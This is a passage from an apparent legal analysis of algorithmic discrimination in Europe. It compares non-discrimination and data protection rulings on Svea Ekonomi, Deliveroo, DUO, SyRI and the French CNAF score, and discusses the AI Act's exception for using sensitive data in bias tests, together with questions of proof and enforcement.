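These points are stronger against individual rights than against the fairness principle, which binds the controller even if nobody invokes it. The Dutch authority opened its investigation on its own initiative after a tip in 2017, and it thought the breaches had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people. In *Mousse*, an association brought the complaint. Recital 71 also calls for appropriate statistical procedures, which gives an authority some grounds to examine the method of inference when a company applies a model to identified people. An authority could therefore stop the deposit rule for the whole postcode without hearing from any resident, but it would first have to learn of the rule. In the benefits case, the director-general of the tax administration told the authority in July 2017 that nationality was not a selection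 criterion, and the office did not correct this until April 2019.

### Brazil's separate principle

Legislators could remove some of the doubt by explicitly addressing discrimination in data protection law. Brazil did so in its 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD. Article 6 lists non-discrimination alongside principles such as necessity and transparency, and forbids processing for "unlawful or abusive" discriminatory purposes. "Abusive" presumably adds something to "unlawful", so the principle could plausibly cover a disadvantage that no equality law prohibits.

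But the Brazilian wording refers to purposes. The electricity company wants to avoid bad debts and does not know who lives in the postcode, so Alice would have to persuade a court that a discriminatory effect is enough. Article 20 of the same law might help her more. If a company refuses to explain the criteria behind an automated decision because they are a trade secret, the Brazilian data protection authority may audit the processing for discriminatory aspects.

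## Systems judged under both laws

European countries mostly leave data protection law to a data protection authority, and non-discrimination law to courts, tribunals and equality bodies. Decisions about the same system under the two laws can therefore come years apart and start from different complaints. This happened to Svea Ekonomi, a Swedish finance company that decided which customers of Finnish online shops could buy on credit.

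### A credit score built on other people's debts

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online, and Svea refused him credit. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, neither Svea's records nor the credit register showed any missed payments. Svea had not asked about his income. An outside scoring service had rated him by his sex, age, first language and place of residence, giving fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

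The company first told him it did not have to give reasons, then explained that the score ignored individual solvency and might seem unfair to him. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reach a settlement and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once.

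The tribunal accepted that a lender may assess creditworthiness, but took this to mean assessing the applicant's own payment history, income and assets. *Regulating the Black Box* (Haipola, 2019) quotes its criticism of Svea for ignoring such information "even though these factors would have favoured extending credit". The tribunal's objections to the four characteristics differed. It ruled out sex because of *Test-Achats*, the judgment on insurance premiums. It considered that scoring by first language would in practice separate customers along ethnic lines. It accepted that age might be relevant for very young applicants. It found that Svea had not shown that figures for an area of residence proved anything about one resident's ability to repay.

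AlgorithmWatch reports a stronger version of the last point, that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from an address, even with statistical methods. That claim is too strong, because 5% of customers in Alice's postcode left unpaid debts and none did elsewhere, so her address carries some information. The tribunal's better argument is that a lender should not use the neighbours' records when it could look at the applicant's own, and Alice could make the same argument about her deposit.

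The decision is a weaker precedent for cases about residence alone, because the tribunal considered four characteristics together and three of them are more familiar grounds of discrimination. The ombudsman had raised residence in February 2017, after a complaint that Svea had refused credit because many people in the applicant's area could not pay their debts. The Finnish news site MTV Uutiset reported that the ombudsman was concerned such a practice could also discriminate indirectly by ethnic origin. Svea's country manager, Pasi Väre, later told MTV Uutiset that the company had expressed itself badly and that residence was only one part of an individual assessment.

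The tribunal prohibited the practice and gave Svea six months to comply, with a fine of 100,000 euros if it did not. Svea announced an appeal but never filed one. The order protected future applicants but gave the man no compensation, which claimants in Finland have to seek from an ordinary court.

Haipola criticises the ombudsman's suggestion that a lender check an applicant's finances individually only if the automated score led to a refusal. People from favoured groups would get credit without any questions, while others would have to prove that they could afford it. The criticism is fair, although the suggestion would probably have helped this applicant. Checking everybody's income would avoid the problem, but Svea would have to collect more personal data from all its customers. The principle of data minimisation does not rule that out, because income is necessary for judging whether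 somebody can repay a loan.

The data protection side of the case began with a different complaint. GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint* identifies the complainant as an 83-year-old man who had also wanted building supplies. Svea applied a fixed upper age limit and apparently turned him away for being too old. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the company had marked the other customer down partly for being young.

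The Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman, a separate authority from the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, announced its decision in April 2019. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the Ombudsman held that age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay, and that the age limit was incompatible with the Finnish Credit Information Act. It also treated the online service as automated decision-making under the contract exception in Article 22. Svea had to change how it assessed creditworthiness and tell the complainant how the system worked, its role in the refusal and the consequences for him. It also had to rewrite its general information for applicants, which was too vague for them to understand the grounds of a decision.

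The two orders overlap only partly. The data protection notice does not mention sex, language or residence, although Svea's score had used all three. The tribunal banned a discriminatory method but did not make Svea explain its model to customers. A lender that replaced the four characteristics with other data, such as the applicant's shopping habits, could comply with much of the tribunal's order and still not tell applicants why it had refused them.

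The result also depended on Finland's broad equality law. The EU directives would have covered sex and, with more difficulty, language as a sign of ethnic origin, but in consumer credit they cover neither age nor residence.

### Deliveroo's reliable riders

In Italy, three trade union organisations sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in the Bologna labour court over the system riders used to book their working hours, so no individual rider had to come forward.

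Riders booked sessions for the following week through an app. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., when many of the good sessions had gone. The statistics measured how often a rider worked at the busiest times of the weekend and how reliably the rider turned up for booked sessions. Failing to appear, or cancelling less than 24 hours before a session, lowered a rider's reliability statistic. Software determined the booking order without a manager reviewing individual cases.

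Suppose two riders each book 20 sessions and miss one. The first overslept and the second joined a strike. Both have a reliability of 95%, and both may drop into a later booking group. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court held that the system put riders who took part in union action at a particular disadvantage, because it penalised them exactly as it penalised riders who had no good reason to stay away. The court made the same point about riders who were ill or had to look after a child.

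Deliveroo's software already made exceptions for riders who had had an accident at work and for failures of the app, so the court concluded that the company had chosen not to consider other reasons. The court did not require the unions to show how many strikers had lost sessions, because the rule could put strikers at a disadvantage.

The protected ground was less straightforward. The Italian decree that implements the Employment Equality Directive protects "personal beliefs", which the court interpreted to include union activity. The Court of Justice later excluded trade union beliefs from the directive in *L.F.*, but Italian law can still protect them. A court in a country whose law follows the directive more closely might have had to rely on another ground, such as disability for riders with a long-term illness.

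The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros and to publish the decision. Deliveroo had already abandoned the booking system in November 2020, so the judgment did not change riders' schedules.

The Italian data protection authority had inspected Deliveroo in June 2019, before that judgment. In July 2021 it fined the company 2.5 million euros for unlawfully processing the data of about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo had told riders too little about how the software assigned orders and sessions, and it lacked adequate safeguards for automated decisions, such as a way to obtain human intervention. It also recorded riders' locations every 12 seconds while they worked and kept their routes for six months. The authority ordered regular checks that the algorithms' results were correct, partly to reduce the risk of discrimination.

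Non-discrimination law probably would not have covered the tracking, because Deliveroo tracked all riders in the same way. Data protection law would have been harder to apply to the strike. The 95% reliability score was accurate for both riders, and explaining the rule clearly would not have moved the striker up the queue. The authority could have used the fairness principle, but the unions had a more precise rule in non-discrimination law.

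The two laws are also in tension here. To treat a strike or an illness differently from oversleeping, Deliveroo would have to learn why a rider was absent, and the answer could reveal union membership or health, both special categories of data. Letting riders mark an absence as justified without giving the reason would have limited the intrusion, though some would misuse this option. Dropping the reliability score avoided the problem entirely.

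### Student grants and the distance from the parents' home

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. Some students register at a friend's or relative's address while still living at home, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide whom to check for this. The profile was a set of fixed rules written by people, not a machine learning model. Students got a higher risk score if they were in vocational education rather than university, were younger, or lived closer to their parents.

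Employees used the score to select students for further checks, not to decide whether they kept the grant. Inspectors could then visit the registered address or question the neighbours. If they concluded that the student did not live there, DUO demanded the extra money back and could add a fine of up to half that amount. A student who had received 200 euros extra a month for 20 months could therefore owe 6,000 euros. Between 2013 and 2022, DUO checked about 21,500 students.

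The three criteria are neutral on their face, but some groups meet them much more often than others. Students with a migration background were more likely to attend vocational education, and many who moved out stayed near their families. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that, according to lawyers, about 97% of several hundred students accused of this kind of fraud had a migration background. These students were the lawyers' clients, not a random sample of everyone DUO had checked, so the figure could not prove how the profile worked. Later research with data from the national statistics office confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others.

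This matters even if inspectors judge every case correctly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 students belong to a minority and 9,000 do not, and one in ten in each group breaks the rule. The profile gives a high score to 300 minority students and 900 others. The agency checks a third of each, so it checks 100 minority students (10% of the minority) and 300 others (3.3% of the rest). If the profile doesn't predict who breaks the rule, inspectors find 10 of the 100 minority students who broke it and 30 of the 900 rule-breakers among the other students.

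| | Minority students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Rule-breakers | 100 | 900 |
| Checked | 100 (10%) | 300 (3.3%) |
| Rule-breakers found | 10 (10%) | 30 (3.3%) |

A minority student who breaks the rule is three times as likely to be caught as another student who does the same. The agency's records would then seem to confirm the profile, as with the extra police patrols in immigrant neighbourhoods.

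DUO stopped using the profile in June 2023, after the press reports. An external investigation concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on 1 March 2024. Because the government accepted the conclusion, no court had to decide whether "migration background", a statistical category based on where people and their parents were born, is the same as ethnic origin. Danish tenants lost on a similar point in 2026.

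In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority separately found that DUO had no objective justification for treating students differently by type of education, distance and age. DUO had relied on assumptions about who was likely to cheat without properly establishing that they were right. The authority concluded that the selection was discriminatory and that the processing was therefore unlawful.

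This finding resembles the case of Alice's deposit more than the authority's earlier decisions on childcare benefits do, because those concerned nationality. Neither type of education nor distance from one's parents is on any of the lists compared earlier. A student from a long-established Dutch family could rely on the finding if she attended a vocational college and rented a room near her mother's home.

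The electricity company could still argue that its case differs from DUO's because it is private and no equally open-ended prohibition applies to its prices. DUO is a public body, and Article 1 of the Dutch constitution prohibits discrimination on any ground whatsoever, so the authority could have reached the same result under the narrow reading of fairness. The finding supports the wide reading of the fairness principle, but it does not prove that an authority would apply that reading to Alice.

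The students' main remedy came from the government, which in November 2024 set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, about 6,000 euros each on average. It decided to reverse the fines and repayments without first establishing who had lived at home, so some people who broke the rule will get money back. This is easier to defend because others who broke the rule were much less likely to be checked, and because the government could not realistically reconstruct where thousands of students had lived ten years earlier.

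Non-discrimination law alone would have let the students argue that they were discriminated against based on ethnic origin, but only once someone had the figures to support this. Most of them could not have known which criteria DUO used or that other students received fewer visits. The data protection authority could investigate the criteria, but its finding alone would not have led to any fines being repaid.

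### SyRI and the neighbourhoods under investigation

DUO's profile scored individual students anywhere in the country. With SyRI (system risk indication), the Dutch government first chose a neighbourhood and then searched it for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Projects covered parts of Rotterdam, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The state confirmed in court that it had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

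The law allowed agencies to combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, benefits, debts, education and civic integration. An intermediary replaced names with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. Someone might match the model if they received a benefit for people living alone while other records suggested a second resident. The intermediary restored the identities of people who matched, and the labour inspectorate analysed their cases further before sending risk reports to the agencies involved.

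Officials still had to investigate a report before ending anyone's benefit. But the report could stay in a register for up to two years, and the state told the people concerned only if they asked. It announced each project in the official gazette, which few residents of Rotterdam read. It kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour.

Several civil rights organisations and the trade union federation FNV challenged the legislation. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, mainly because it was not transparent or verifiable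 enough. Nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or which data had led to a report. The court used the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8.

Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court that SyRI singled out poor people and stigmatised the places where they lived. The court saw a risk that the system would make unintended connections based on bias, for example against people of lower socio-economic status or with an immigration background. But it could not test whether this had happened, because it had not seen the model. It also said that using the system only in problem districts did not necessarily breach Article 8.

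The claimants won without proving discrimination, which they probably could not have done. They had no statistics on who had matched the model. Dutch equal treatment legislation does not prohibit discrimination based on residence, and the state could have answered a claim based on ethnic origin by keeping the model and the results secret, although that secrecy counted against it under Article 8.

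The judgment does not settle whether a more transparent system would be lawful. The government could publish the criteria, inform every resident and still search only Hillesluis and never a wealthy suburb. Residents would then have to argue discrimination. They might be able to rely on Article 14 of the Convention, since the use of their data would fall within the scope of Article 8. But as *Carson* showed, the Strasbourg court may accept a difference based on residence fairly easily.

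The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding force, and the government did not appeal. The ruling protected every neighbourhood, including those that had not yet had a project, but it did not compensate people who had already appeared in a risk report.

### The French family benefits score

A similar dispute in France explicitly combines the two laws. CNAF, the national family benefits fund, gives each recipient a monthly risk score to help choose whom to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, reports that the system uses more than 32 million people's data and produces more than 13 million scores a month. The association leads the case against the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

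According to the association, having a low income, being unemployed, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits each raise the score. In 2023 it obtained the code of older versions and reported further factors, including living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and spending much of one's income on rent. So the system seems to have used poverty both directly and through the recipient's address. Xenidis notes that CNAF released only the code of former models and partly blacked-out lists of variables.

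CNAF describes the score as an aid to its inspectors. CNAF (2026) explains that local offices also select files because of inconsistencies in the data or reports from partners and third parties. It also uses recipients' data in campaigns to help people claim benefits they are missing. These campaigns matter for the legal analysis because they show that CNAF can use much the same information about poor households to help them.

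Fifteen organisations filed the case on 15 October 2024, after the fund's director did not answer their request to abandon the system. French law treats such silence as a refusal. In a brief published by La Quadrature du Net, they argue that targeting single-parent families discriminates directly by sex. Indirect discrimination is the more natural argument, because the rule also raises the scores of single fathers, but women head more than four in five single-parent families in France. The claim of direct discrimination is stronger for disability benefits, because only people with disabilities receive them.

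The French grounds of economic vulnerability and place of residence fit the system's variables unusually well, so the dispute will probably depend more on justification. CNAF can argue that benefits tied to changing incomes lead to more mistakes, so checking these recipients finds more wrong payments. This is plausible, since someone with irregular work has to report many more changes than someone on a stable salary. But it suggests that the errors come from the rules rather than from recipients' dishonesty, and CNAF has a less intrusive way to prevent them, since France began pre-filling recipients' income declarations for the main benefits concerned in 2025.

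The data protection arguments start earlier, when CNAF processes millions of households' data each month in order to check far fewer of them. CNAF must show that this processing is necessary. Article 22 could apply if inspectors follow the score closely, as the Court of Justice held for credit scores in the *SCHUFA* case. The claimants would also have to show that selection for a check affects people significantly, which is easier to show for an intrusive home inspection than for a request for one missing payslip. If CNAF chose people at random, the discrimination claim would largely disappear, but inspectors could still demand more information than they needed. Conversely, a score that used only a few lawfully collected facts could still send inspectors mainly to poor households.

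The system changed during the case. In later submissions, La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out that CNAF published a new version of its algorithm on 15 January 2026, but was still arguing in court five days later that the code of its current version had to remain secret. The new version has been in use since January and combines two models that analyse the previous two years of data. CNAF also adopted a charter on algorithms and set up an ethics committee that includes users' associations and outside experts. If the court examines only the old version, a victory for the claimants might not affect the scores that people receive now. If it examines the new one, the claimants will have to show that the bias they found in older code is still present.

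Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, bringing the total to 25, and the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, has also made submissions. The coalition's press release, ENAR's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), cites a 2025 internal study that the claimants say acknowledged discriminatory effects. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the Court of Justice. In January, the exchange of written arguments was nearly over and they expected a hearing in the spring. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling since.

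### The five cases side by side

| System | Main inputs | Non-discrimination law | Data protection or privacy law | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi | Sex, age, first language, residence | Direct discrimination (2018) | Unlawful age limit, poor explanations (2019) | Ban backed by a conditional fine of €100,000; order to change and explain the system |
| Deliveroo | Missed sessions, work at peak times | Indirect discrimination (2020) | Opaque automated management, excessive tracking (2021) | €50,000 for the unions; fine of €2.5 million |
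| DUO | Type of education, age, distance from parents | Indirect discrimination, accepted by the government (2024) | Unjustified differentiation, so unlawful processing (2024) | €61 million to repay students |
| SyRI | Up to 17 categories of government data | No finding | Violation of the right to private life (2020) | Legislation lost its binding force |
| CNAF | Low income, unemployment, certain benefits | Pending in January 2026 | Pending in January 2026 | None by January 2026 |

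## Sensitive data, proof and enforcement

The auditors who first examined DUO's risk profile for student grants had no data on the students' ethnic origin. According to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), they therefore tested for bias against groups that non-discrimination law does not protect. Such a test can raise a suspicion but cannot show that a rule disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

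The electricity company has the same problem. It needs to know who belongs to the minority to find out how many minority customers its deposit rule affects. But Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, even if the company only guesses it from surnames. Deleting ethnic origin from its records would not help, because the postcode would still be there and the disadvantage would be harder to see.

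Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the strict rules on special categories of data are partly meant to fight discrimination. A company that doesn't record its customers' ethnic origins can't use that information to turn people away, but it also can't easily check whether its software accidentally discriminates by ethnic origin.

### Whether the GDPR already allows bias tests

In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR's exceptions rarely cover such a check. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely. A job applicant may fear that refusing to state her ethnic origin will lose her the job, so her consent is generally invalid. An employer could ask all applicants after filling the post, but people may refuse, and those who answer may not be representative.

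Suppose 200 minority applicants and 800 others apply for jobs, and hiring software selects 20 of the first group and 160 of the second for an interview. The selection rates are 10% and 20%. If half of the 180 rejected minority applicants refuse to state their origin and everyone else answers, the employer counts only 110 minority applicants, 20 of whom got an interview. Their selection rate then appears to be 18%, which hides most of the bias.

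Another exception covers legal claims, but on the usual interpretation it requires an actual or imminent dispute, so a company cannot use it for routine checks. The exceptions for substantial public interest and for statistics need a basis in EU or national law. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no member state that had passed such a law for testing AI. The United Kingdom adopted one in 2018 but has since left the EU.

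Private companies would need to point to a specific exception to process sensitive data, so for them it is too optimistic to say, as some equality scholars do, that the conflict between data protection law and non-discrimination law is largely a myth. That view is more plausible for national statistics offices, which have their own statutory powers. Data from the Dutch statistics office eventually confirmed the bias in DUO's profile.

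In *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum discuss arguments for and against legislators creating a new exception. Organisations could use the data to find and correct unintended discrimination. But storing people's ethnic origin or religion is itself intrusive and creates a risk of leaks, and an organisation could collect the data under the pretext of testing for bias and use them for something else.

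### The conditions in the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data if this was "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, subject to six conditions. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes. Only authorised staff may see the data, and the provider must document their access. It may not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed sensitive data.

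Van Bekkum considers the strict necessity requirement hard to meet, because the Court of Justice requires the least intrusive measure that still works. The provider should decide in advance which bias it is looking for, and use a sample if that is enough. For example, a bank with 500,000 loan applicants, 5% of them from a minority, might refuse 20% of minority applicants and 10% of the others. It could discover this without knowing everyone's origin. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 250 minority applicants, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

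The provider also has to decide what counts as ethnic origin. It could ask people to describe themselves or apply fixed categories, and van Bekkum thinks both methods are compatible with human rights. The methods can give different results, since a man with Turkish grandparents might call himself Dutch while an employer who reads his surname treats him as Turkish. The employer's perception may be more relevant to a discrimination test, but recording it would give the man a label he rejects.

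*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a recruiter that collects sensitive data to correct a bias and later uses them for marketing, which would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. Detecting such misuse is harder than establishing that it is illegal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that providers apply the conditions for using sensitive data at their own discretion, and might do so inconsistently or deliberately stretch them. Heavy fines give providers a reason to be careful only if an authority is likely to check.

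Van Bekkum also found the exception too narrow in some respects. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system somebody else has developed. It covered only bias in the development data, although bias can also come from how a customer uses the system. It also applied only to high-risk systems. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that the dating app Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Breeze could not use Article 10(5) to check whether the adjustment worked.

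### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. It keeps the exception for providers of high-risk systems and extends it, under the same conditions, to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, so Breeze could now rely on it. According to the recitals, deployers can also cause bias, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools for assessing applications for permits or licences.

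The main dispute was whether organisations could use sensitive data where "necessary", as the European Commission had proposed, or only where "strictly necessary". In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, which the National Law Review summarises, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping strict necessity, a clear scope and robust safeguards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that included strict necessity. The final text requires strict necessity of everyone who uses the exception.

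Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarizes the new article, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. A provider of hiring software can therefore already use sensitive data to check for bias, although its duty to check starts only in December 2027.

The Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR is a separate package (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) and is still pending. In it, the Commission proposed a further exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training data even though the developer tried to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using or disclosing them. The exception would not allow a company to collect data on ethnic origin for a bias test.

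Article 4a also covers only AI. Van Bekkum thinks that traditional software following fixed rules is in principle excluded, although the context can matter. This could leave out both DUO's profile and the electricity company's postcode rule. An organisation could therefore test a complicated machine learning model for ethnic bias but might not be allowed to test a simple list of rules. National legislators could allow such tests through their own law on grounds of substantial public interest.

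A company that can use Article 4a still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible, since Article 10 requires them to look for bias. But the amendment states that it creates no such obligation for the organisations it has added. They would more likely have to rely on a legitimate interest, and people could then object to the use of their data. If many did, the sample would be skewed in the same way as when people refuse consent.

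The exception still seems justified, because a company cannot correct a bias it has no way to detect. The risk of misuse would be smaller if the company never held the sensitive data. Where national law allows, a statistics office could match a customer list with its own records and return only the percentages. Van Bekkum thinks providers may receive anonymised data from such offices. If that option is available and works, the strict necessity requirement may even oblige the company to use it.

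### Tests that need no exception

Income and postcode are not special categories of data, so the electricity company can test for bias against poor areas without Article 4a. It already knows its customers' postcodes, and official income figures for small areas identify nobody if enough people live there. It could quickly compare average deposits in the poorest and richest areas. It would still need a legal basis and could not collect more data than necessary. Some information about income does fall into a special category. For example, a record that somebody receives a disability benefit is health data.

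Sex and age are not special categories either. Employers often have both in their files and can check whether their software rejects more women or more people over 50. The obstacle therefore concerns four of the six grounds in the equality directives: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation.

For poor areas the difficulty comes after the test, since none of the four directives would require the company to change anything.

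### How the burden of proof shifts

Alice gains little from a bias test if the company keeps the result to itself. Non-discrimination law helps her by shifting the burden of proof. Under Article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. If it cannot, it loses, even if the court is still unsure what happened.

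The rule developed from equal pay cases. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), a Danish employer added individual supplements to basic wages, and employees could not tell how it calculated them. Men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. This reasoning fits an opaque algorithm well, but a rejected job applicant usually knows only her own result, without the kind of comparative figures that the women in *Danfoss* had for average wages.

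Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, was in that position. In 2006 she applied to a German company for a job whose requirements she met. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised a similar position and rejected her again. It gave no reasons. She suspected that the company had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

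In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to know whether the company had hired somebody else, or on what criteria. But a national court may treat an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. In this case, it could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice failed to invite her to an interview. The German Federal Labour Court nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2013. *Meister* puts some pressure on employers to disclose information, but claimants cannot know in advance whether a national court will count a refusal against the employer.

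Alice is in a stronger position than Meister, because official statistics describe the areas that a postcode rule affects. Suppose she shows that newcomers pay a deposit of 1,000 euros in her postcode and 100 in the next one, and that the minority makes up 60% of residents in her postcode but 10% in the wider area. A court could presume a particular disadvantage from this. The company would then have to show that its customers differ from the residents, or justify the deposit. Hardly anyone could make a similar case against hiring software that screens CVs from all over the country.

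Alice could also gather information about her neighbours' origin. The exception for legal claims can cover a claimant once there is a real dispute, though it does not help a company with routine checks. She may also ask the court to order the company to produce its customer records. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a Swedish dispute about hours worked on a building site, the Court held that a judge deciding whether to order the production of a staff register must weigh the interests of the people in it. The judge can limit the order, for instance by requiring codes in place of names. So a company cannot refuse just by citing other people's privacy.

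### What one person's explanation can prove

Before she goes to court, Alice can use Article 15 of the GDPR to obtain a copy of her own data without saying why she wants it. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a German patient wanted his records because he suspected his dentist of a mistake. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to a free first copy, even if his aim was to prepare a claim. The Commission's pending proposal to amend the GDPR would let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. Such a rule could deprive discrimination claimants of one of their cheapest sources of evidence, depending on how courts interpret "abuse".

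Article 15 also covers the logic behind an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the assessment. The company cited trade secrecy, and the information it did provide suggested that CK's credit was good, which did not explain the refusal.

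In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company could tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

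This right is tied to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, which since *SCHUFA* include some credit scores. Alice might therefore first have to show that the deposit affects her significantly. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a similar right for certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final choice.

Suppose Alice asks what her deposit would have been if she had lived in the next postcode and everything else had been the same. The company has to answer that it would have been 100 euros. She now knows that a rule based on postcode adds 900 euros to her deposit, and that nothing in her payment record explains the difference. That gives her the neutral criterion she needs for a claim of indirect discrimination, and a reason to look up who lives in the two areas.

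The company's answer to Alice does not prove that the rule disadvantages an ethnic group, because it concerns only her own data. She would get the same answer whether 600 or 100 of the 1,000 customers in her postcode belonged to the minority.

By contrast, the Finnish man whom Svea refused credit suffered direct discrimination, because he would have received it if he had been a woman. If a company admits that changing only an applicant's sex would have changed the result, that explanation alone nearly proves the case.

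An explanation can also mislead if a model combines several characteristics. Suppose the company demands the high deposit from anyone with at least two of three features: an address in the postcode, a previous address there, and a prepaid phone. If an applicant with all three asks about each in turn, the company could truthfully tell her that changing any one of them would not have lowered her deposit, because she would still have the other two. Yet two of the three features concern where she has lived. She would have to ask about combinations, and she can do that only if she knows or guesses which ones matter.

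If an association collected explanations from 200 residents, it could reconstruct much of the rule. But those residents would have chosen to take part, like the lawyers' clients in the DUO case, so the figures might not represent all customers.

Under the EU's equal pay directive (Directive 2023/970), which member states had to implement by 7 June 2026, workers can ask for the average pay of women and men who do the same work or work of equal value. An employer that has breached its transparency duties generally has to prove that it did not discriminate, whereas in *Meister* the Court of Justice left the consequence to the national court. Electricity customers have no comparable right to average deposits by ethnic origin, and their supplier would usually lack the figures too, because of Article 9 of the GDPR.

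### Who can investigate and who can fine

A data protection authority can obtain much more information than a customer who asks for an explanation. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can demand all the information it needs, enter the company's premises and inspect its equipment. It can also order the company to change or stop its processing. For breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of Article 22, the maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An electricity company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 80 million euros. The limits are half as high for failing to carry out an impact assessment.

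The authority cannot award compensation, so Alice would have to sue for it. Nor does the authority have to fine every offender. In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21, 2024), a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission, and the bank had disciplined the employee. The Court of Justice held that the authority did not have to act if no further measure was necessary. Member states may also exempt public bodies from fines, and Germany largely does. The authority could order a German benefits agency to stop using a biased algorithm, but normally could not fine it.

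Equality bodies have traditionally had weaker powers, and these vary a lot between countries. Two directives from 2024 set minimum standards. Directive 2024/1499 covers discrimination based on ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as sex discrimination in social security and in goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination in employment. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to implement them, but Germany missed the deadline.

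Under these directives, equality bodies must be independent and have enough staff and money for their tasks. They must be able to investigate suspected discrimination, with effective access to the information they need, although a state may give this task to another authority. They can state their conclusions in an opinion or a decision, but each state chooses whether the result is binding. They must also be able to take part in court cases in at least one of three ways: suing on behalf of victims, supporting victims who sue, or suing in their own name in the public interest. The directives require safeguards when equality bodies process data on ethnic origin and other sensitive characteristics, which implies that these bodies will sometimes need such data.

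| | Data protection authority | Equality body |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Can demand information and inspect premises | Can investigate, but a state may give this task to another authority |
| Binding orders | Yes, including a ban on processing | Only if national law allows |
| Fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Only if national law allows |
| Compensation | No, a court decides | Usually through a court or a settlement |
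| Court action | Yes, as national law provides | Yes, in at least one of three ways |
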